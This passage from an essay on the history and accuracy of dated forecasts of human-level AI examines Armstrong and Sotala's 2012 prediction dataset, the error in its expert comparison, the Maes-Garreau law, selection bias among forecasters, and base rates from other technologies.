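A forecast also needs a clearly defined event, even when its dates are clear. Brooks's forecast that electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027 can be graded from sales figures alone. His forecast of a robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog, no earlier than 2048, will need a panel of judges. His forecast for dexterous robot hands is easier to grade than the dog forecast but harder than the car one. He expects the hands to be generally available no earlier than 2030 and, he hopes, by 2040, but graders will first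 need to agree on what a hand must be able to pick up.

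## Patterns across many dated forecasts

Finding errors that many forecasters share requires comparing many forecasts. Armstrong and Sotala did this in 2012 with the 95 forecasts in their collection that gave a date for human-level AI. Jonathan Wang and Brian Potter had searched the literature for them. The Singularity Institute, which had once made such a forecast itself, paid for the work.

Armstrong turned each forecast into a single year, and some of his choices affect the results. A forecast made in 2000 that AI would arrive "within thirty years" becomes 2015 if he takes the midpoint of the range, or 2030 if he treats it as an end date. He also counted each survey as one forecast, so Michie's 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists had the same weight as one journalist's guess. Armstrong published the spreadsheet in *AI timeline prediction data* and encouraged readers to decide on their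 own rules first, then work out the years from a copy that leaves out his.

Gaps of fifty years between predicted dates were common, and Armstrong and colleagues later gave the standard deviation as 26 years, leaving out dates after 2100. If the dates roughly follow a bell curve, about 70% of these forecasters would be wrong by more than a decade even in the most favourable case, where human-level AI arrived in the average predicted year.

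### About twenty years away

Thirty-four of the 95 forecasts, or 36%, put human-level AI 16 to 25 years ahead. In an August 2012 blog post, *AI timeline predictions*, Armstrong gave a figure of 40% for 15 to 25 years, after leaving out forecasts of more than 75 years.

A common explanation for twenty-year forecasts is self-interest. AI that is twenty years away is close enough to interest people in the forecaster's work, but the forecaster may have retired before anyone can show that he was wrong. This may be true of some forecasters, but a 30-year-old researcher will still be working at 50, when the forecast can be checked.

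People can also keep saying "about twenty years" for an honest reason. Suppose a forecaster thinks that human-level AI has a 3% chance of arriving in any given year, if it has not arrived already. If *p* is the yearly chance, her median wait is:

years = ln(0.5) / ln(1 − *p*)

A forecaster who gives human-level AI a constant 3% chance of arriving each year, if it hasn't already, would have a median forecast of about 23 years. She would say "about 23 years" in 1975 and again in 2005, because thirty years without human-level AI would not change her yearly figure. In 1975 she would have given a 21% chance to there being no human-level AI by 2026, which is too high for the outcome to refute her, even though her repeated forecasts would look foolish on a chart.

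AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions* notes that people can reasonably keep predicting AI the same number of years away as time passes, and it finds the evidence for the self-interest explanation weak. It still counts this constant horizon as some evidence against the forecasts, because forecasters using information about the state of the field should have changed their answers as the field changed.

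A separate page, AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, reports a correlation of only 0.13 between the year of a forecast and the number of years it looked ahead. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no straight-line relationship. If everyone had predicted roughly the same year, forecasts would have looked ahead about one year less with each passing year, and the correlation would be close to −1. But most of the forecasts came from a period of about twenty years, which is too short to show much about how people have made forecasts since the 1950s.

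### The mistake about experts

Armstrong and Sotala also concluded that experts and non-experts gave much the same dates, but this result came from misreading a spreadsheet. They counted 62 expert forecasts, of which 21 (34%) were for dates 16 to 25 years ahead, and 33 non-expert forecasts, of which 13 (39%) were.

Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for whether a person was an expert, only one for how the person had arrived at the date. One possible entry was "expert authority", which seems to have meant either that an expert gave a date without explaining it or that a non-expert relied on what experts thought. Exactly 62 forecasts had this label. Moravec, Kurzweil, Good and Brooks therefore appeared on both sides of the comparison, depending on whether they had given reasons each time. The "experts" included Brad Darrach,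 the journalist whose *Life* article Minsky disowned, but not Ben Goertzel.

Sotala (2016) accepted the correction in a post also called *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, and attributed the error to a misunderstanding between him and Armstrong about what the data meant. He pointed out that Grace could find it only because they had published their data. By then, Armstrong and colleagues had repeated the claim in their 2014 paper.

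Armstrong made a new comparison for Grace's article, using four groups based on what people actually worked on.

| Group | 10 to 25 years ahead | More than 75 years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers on general AI | 54% | 8% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |
| All | 36% | 22% |

The groups now look different, but they are tiny. The percentages fit groups of about 13, 15, 22 and 8 forecasts, and if so, the 13% in the fourth row is one person's forecast. We can fairly safely conclude that people working on general AI expected it sooner than other AI researchers did, but the table can't show which group knew more.

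### Forecasts timed to the forecaster's death

Kevin Kelly, an editor of *Wired*, proposed in 2007 that people tend to predict that a technology they hope for will arrive at the end of their own lives, just in time to save them. He called this the Maes-Garreau law, after Pattie Maes of MIT and the writer Joel Garreau.

Sotala tested the law by estimating when each forecaster could expect to die and comparing this with the forecast date. He could do this for 55 forecasts, and only 12 of them (22%) fell within five years of the expected death, before or after. An earlier count had found 6 out of 37 (16%). About 17% would fall in that window by chance if the gaps between forecast date and expected death were spread evenly from thirty years before to thirty years after. If the law held, the share would be much larger than 22%.

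Comparing forecasters' ages with their forecasts tests the Maes-Garreau law more directly. If the law were true, older people would predict AI much sooner than younger people. A 70-year-old might put it fifteen years away, and a 30-year-old fifty years away. AI Impacts found practically no correlation (−0.017) between age and predicted time to AI.

A weaker version of the law, that people like to think they will live to see AI, is harder to rule out. But about twenty years is within the remaining lifetime of most people who publish forecasts, so a forecast that far ahead would fit this version whether or not the forecaster was thinking about death.

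### Forecasts that had failed by 2012

Fifteen of the 95 predicted dates had passed when Armstrong and Sotala wrote their paper. They found that the horizons of these failed forecasts were similar to those of the whole collection, and inferred that recent forecasters were probably making the same mistakes as earlier ones.

AI Impacts argues that this inference is wrong, because a forecast can't be counted as a failure until its predicted date has passed. By 2012, a 1995 forecast that AI would arrive in ten years could be counted as a failure, but one that gave thirty years could not. The forecasts known to have failed are therefore mostly old or short-range.

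The effect is large even in a simple case. Suppose that thirty people make forecasts in each of 1980, 1990, 2000 and 2010, and that each time ten of them predict human-level AI within ten years, ten within twenty and ten within thirty. It has not arrived by the end of 2010.

| Horizon | Forecasts made | Known to have failed by the end of 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 40 | 30 |
| 20 years | 40 | 20 |
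| 30 years | 40 | 10 |

Forecasts with short horizons come due sooner, so if forecasters' habits had stayed the same, the failed forecasts should have had noticeably shorter horizons than the rest. For example, ten-year forecasts could make up a third of all forecasts but half of the failed ones. Armstrong and Sotala instead found that the horizons were similar, which suggests, if anything, that habits did change. With only 15 failures, the similarity may also be an accident.

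A direct comparison is a better way to find out whether forecasters' habits changed. AI Impacts compared forecasts made before 2000 with later ones and found that the share of people expecting AI within any given number of years never differed by more than about 15 percentage points, a gap that chance could easily produce. So Armstrong and Sotala may have been right that later forecasters thought much like earlier ones, but the failed forecasts were poor evidence for it.

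Another limitation of their collection is that it can only be used to identify dates that were too early. Nobody had built human-level AI by 2012, so every forecast whose date had passed had failed. Some of the other forecasters may have been far too cautious, but we can't know that until human-level AI is built.

Forecasts about specific feats can reveal both kinds, and the first person to comment on Armstrong's blog post asked whether Armstrong had looked at such forecasts separately. Another commenter, discussing computer Go, expected the contest between people and machines "to be over by 2030 or so". DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, a date error of about −14 years.

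It would be a mistake to judge the forecasts of the 2000s only by those whose dates have passed, just as it was a mistake to judge the whole collection by its 15 failures. For forecasts made from 2000 onwards, AI Impacts gives 2042 as the median year by which people thought human-level AI more likely than not, so more than half were still open in late 2026. The dates that had passed by then, such as Goertzel's 2016 and the end of the Singularity Institute's range in 2020, came from the most optimistic forecasters.

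### Whose forecasts they were

AI Impacts also removed survey summaries, duplicates, forecasts that the same person had repeated within ten years, and entries that were not about general AI. It then added a few missing entries. These changes reduced the dataset from 95 forecasts to 65.

It then recorded up to two years for each person: the latest year by which they had implied AI was unlikely to arrive, and the earliest by which they had implied it was likely to. Someone who says "AI will not be here by 2080" has given only the first. This avoids an oddity in Armstrong's method, which assigns dates fifty years apart to "in about 100 years" and "within about 100 years", although most people would mean nearly the same thing by them. The median was 2033 for the first kind of year and 2037 for the second, compared with 2030 under Armstrong's method. The typical date therefore hardly depends on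 how a reader converts the wording into a year.

It may depend much more on who is in the collection. Muehlhauser sorted the 65 forecasts and found five by the earliest AI scientists, 18 by a close group of futurists who emerged in the 1990s and 23 by people whom Alexander Kruel interviewed in 2011 and 2012. These are the three groups behind his figure of 70%. (He lists another 29 as "other", which would make 75 forecasts rather than 65, so the true share could be nearer 60%.)

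The futurists discussed AI on the same mailing lists, or with people who used those lists, so their 18 dates are weaker evidence than 18 independent opinions would be. The search for forecasts also stayed fairly close to the Singularity Institute, which paid for it and had created LessWrong, the website where Kruel published most of his interviews. Muehlhauser thinks people with contacts in machine learning might have found a quite different set of forecasts.

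The early part of the collection leaves out most of the sceptics. Armstrong noted that people who doubted AI in the first decades of computing tended to call it impossible, so there was no year to plot. He found no forecast from before the 1990s that looked more than fifty years ahead. In AI Impacts' version of the collection, all six forecasts made before 1980 had horizons shorter than the overall median of 30 years. If each forecast were equally likely to fall above or below the median, all six would fall below it one time in 64.

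Six people who chose to publish a date are a poor guide to what their colleagues thought. The median answer in Michie's survey was 50 years, longer than in most surveys since 2005. That figure is rough because respondents could not choose anything between 20 and 50 years, but the survey covered about ten times as many people as the six published forecasts. A few famous AI researchers in the 1970s expected success within 20 years, but most probably did not, contrary to popular belief.

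Later surveys also tended to give later dates than published statements did. The general-AI researchers surveyed at AGI-09 gave a median of 2040 for the Turing test, while statements by similar people gave a median of 2033 for human-level AI. Among other AI researchers, the median was 2062 in Kruel's interviews and 2051 in published statements. The general-AI researchers Kruel interviewed were an exception, with a median two years earlier than in the statements. AI Impacts' *Publication biases toward shorter predictions* estimates that the difference is typically less than a decade. A likely reason for the difference is that people who expect AI in fifteen years have more to write about than people who expect it in eighty.

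Published statements have the same bias as the conference surveys, since optimists are more likely to work on general AI. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that this could make general-AI researchers' dates too early by up to two decades, roughly the gap between their median of 2033 and other AI researchers' median of 2051. General-AI researchers were a small part of the field but made 13 of the 41 statements since 2000, which pulls the overall median earlier.

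Some of the gap may instead reflect the general-AI researchers' better knowledge of the subject. In later surveys, machine-learning researchers moved towards the general-AI researchers' date, which suggests that bias doesn't explain the whole gap. However, a change of opinion is much weaker evidence than an outcome.

### When expert judgement works

Armstrong and Sotala had a theoretical reason, independent of their spreadsheet, to expect bad forecasts. The psychologist James Shanteau had compared tasks that experts do well with tasks they do badly, and found that how well they perform depends more on the type of task than on the type of expert. The table applies some of his conditions for good performance to forecasting the weather, a favourable task, and to predicting the date of human-level AI.

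| What helps experts | Tomorrow's weather | Date of human-level AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt feedback | the next day | decades later |
| Repetition | every day | happens once |
| A problem that splits into parts | pressure, wind, moisture | no agreed list of parts |
| Tools for making the decision | computer models | few |
| Tolerance of some errors | yes | yes |

Weather forecasters who predict rain too often find out within weeks, but an AI researcher who predicts at 35 that AI is twenty years away gets her first clear result at 55, too late to improve through practice. Armstrong and Sotala thought that, of Shanteau's conditions for good expert judgement, only the tolerance of errors clearly favoured people predicting when AI would arrive.

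This argument is a reason to distrust the dates, but it doesn't show whether they are too early or too late, because a forecaster without feedback can be too cautious as easily as too hopeful.

Forecasters can improve their predictions by splitting the problem into parts, fitting a model to existing data, or adding short-term forecasts that will show whether they are on course. Armstrong and Sotala were surprised by how many forecasters did none of these. As examples of dates based purely on feeling, they cited Good's forecast from 1962 and Armstrong's own from 2007. Armstrong had predicted AI for 2207, but by 2012 he no longer stood by that date.

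They also recommended asking experts for a model instead of an answer. When experts do badly, a simple formula built from their own criteria is often more accurate, partly because it applies the criteria consistently. For AI, though, somebody still has to choose the criteria, and nobody can check the formula against past cases because human-level AI has never arrived.

Forecasting benchmark scores is more like forecasting the weather, because results come in every year. Forecasters did better overall in the second year of Steinhardt's contest than in the first, as one would expect from Shanteau's conditions, but two years of results are limited evidence.

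### Steady work and new ideas

Armstrong and Sotala divided technical progress into *grind* and *insight*. Grind is work that people already know how to do, given enough time and money. Insight is an idea that nobody has had yet. They thought people were fairly good at predicting grind. Publishers' release dates for video games, for example, are often too early but seldom absurd, even though making a game involves a lot of creative work.

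Arithmetic helps explain the difference. Suppose a project has 20 steps, each of which takes a year on average with a standard deviation of six months. If the steps' durations are independent, steps that finish early partly offset those that finish late, so the standard deviation of the total is 0.5 × √20, or about 2.2 years. The project will nearly always take between 15 and 25 years.

If the project instead needs only one new idea, which is equally likely to come in any year and takes 20 years on average, there is a 10% chance that the idea comes within about two years and a 10% chance that it takes more than 46. This project has the same average as the first, but a forecast date for it is close to useless.

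In practice, grind is less predictable than this because delays are not independent. A manager who underestimates one step has usually underestimated the others for the same reason. Insight may be more predictable if any one of several ideas would be enough, since only the earliest has to arrive. Armstrong and Sotala accepted this point but wanted good reasons to believe that there were several such routes to AI.

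The Riemann hypothesis, a statement about prime numbers that mathematicians have been trying to prove since the nineteenth century, is an example of a problem that requires pure insight. Mathematicians seldom say when they expect such problems to be solved. They at least know exactly what they have to prove, whereas AI researchers did not know which ideas were missing.

Many forecasts based on computing power treated AI as a problem that steady work would solve, but that assumption alone doesn't make a date more reliable. Moravec's record fits the distinction between steady work and new insight quite well. His date for cheap hardware, where thousands of engineers were improving a known product, was much more accurate than his date for robots that could do simple chores, even though the robot forecast covered a much shorter period.

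### Base rates from other technologies

Without a track record for human-level AI, a forecaster can look at how forecasts about other technologies turned out. A *base rate* is how often comparable forecasts came true. If 40% of dated forecasts made twenty years ahead came true on time, a reader could start by giving a new twenty-year forecast a 40% chance, then adjust for anything special about it.

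Good figures for the accuracy of long-range forecasts are hard to find. In *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, Muehlhauser (2019) examined past exercises that forecast ten or more years ahead and reported that he could learn little of value from their track record. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, and some of the precise ones were difficult to check because the necessary information was hard to find. The forecasters had rarely stated how confident they were, so their calibration can't be measured, and there was usually no simple baseline to compare the forecasts with.

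Each of these gaps affects the base rate. If graders drop the vague forecasts, the rate covers only forecasters who wrote precisely, and they may also have thought more carefully. If nobody stated a probability, a failed long shot counts the same as a failed near-certainty. Without a comparison, a reader can't tell whether a success rate is good. Karnofsky's rates for the three science fiction writers had the same problem.

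The choice of comparison matters even more. One reader of Armstrong's blog post could think of only flying cars and religious predictions of the end of the world as other forecasts that had stayed about fifty years away for decades. A reply cited Eliezer Yudkowsky's usual complaint that people pick the comparison that gives the answer they already expect. Other readers suggested nuclear fusion and space colonies, which were also late. Another pointed to electricity, mass production and artificial fertiliser, which had given people in rich countries an abundance that earlier generations would have found hard to believe. AI could plausibly belong with either the late technologies or the successful ones, and the base rate of success would be low for the first group and high for the second.

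Armstrong and Sotala suggested testing such a pattern by imagining that history had gone slightly differently, changing only things the pattern ignores, and asking whether the pattern would still hold. They tried this on Robin Hanson's model, which dates the next great economic change from the timing of earlier ones, such as farming and industry. If Europe had had little coal, the industrial revolution might have come much later, and the model would then give a different date for AI. Anyone who uses the model therefore has to believe that the timing of the industrial revolution was more or less inevitable, or that it doesn't matter.

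The steady improvement of computer chips did better on the same test. Armstrong and Sotala found it hard to imagine a history in which it would have stopped, short of a major catastrophe or the absence of a market economy. The test shows what else a person has to believe to rely on a pattern, though it doesn't prove the pattern right.

A base rate also depends on the date of the count. In 2012, one reader listed widespread video calls among the technologies that people kept predicting but never got. When another mentioned Skype, a third replied that people mostly used it for audio. By the end of 2020, millions of people were working and going to school by video call. A forecast of video calls that would have counted as a failure in 2012 would therefore have counted in 2021 as right about the technology but decades too early.
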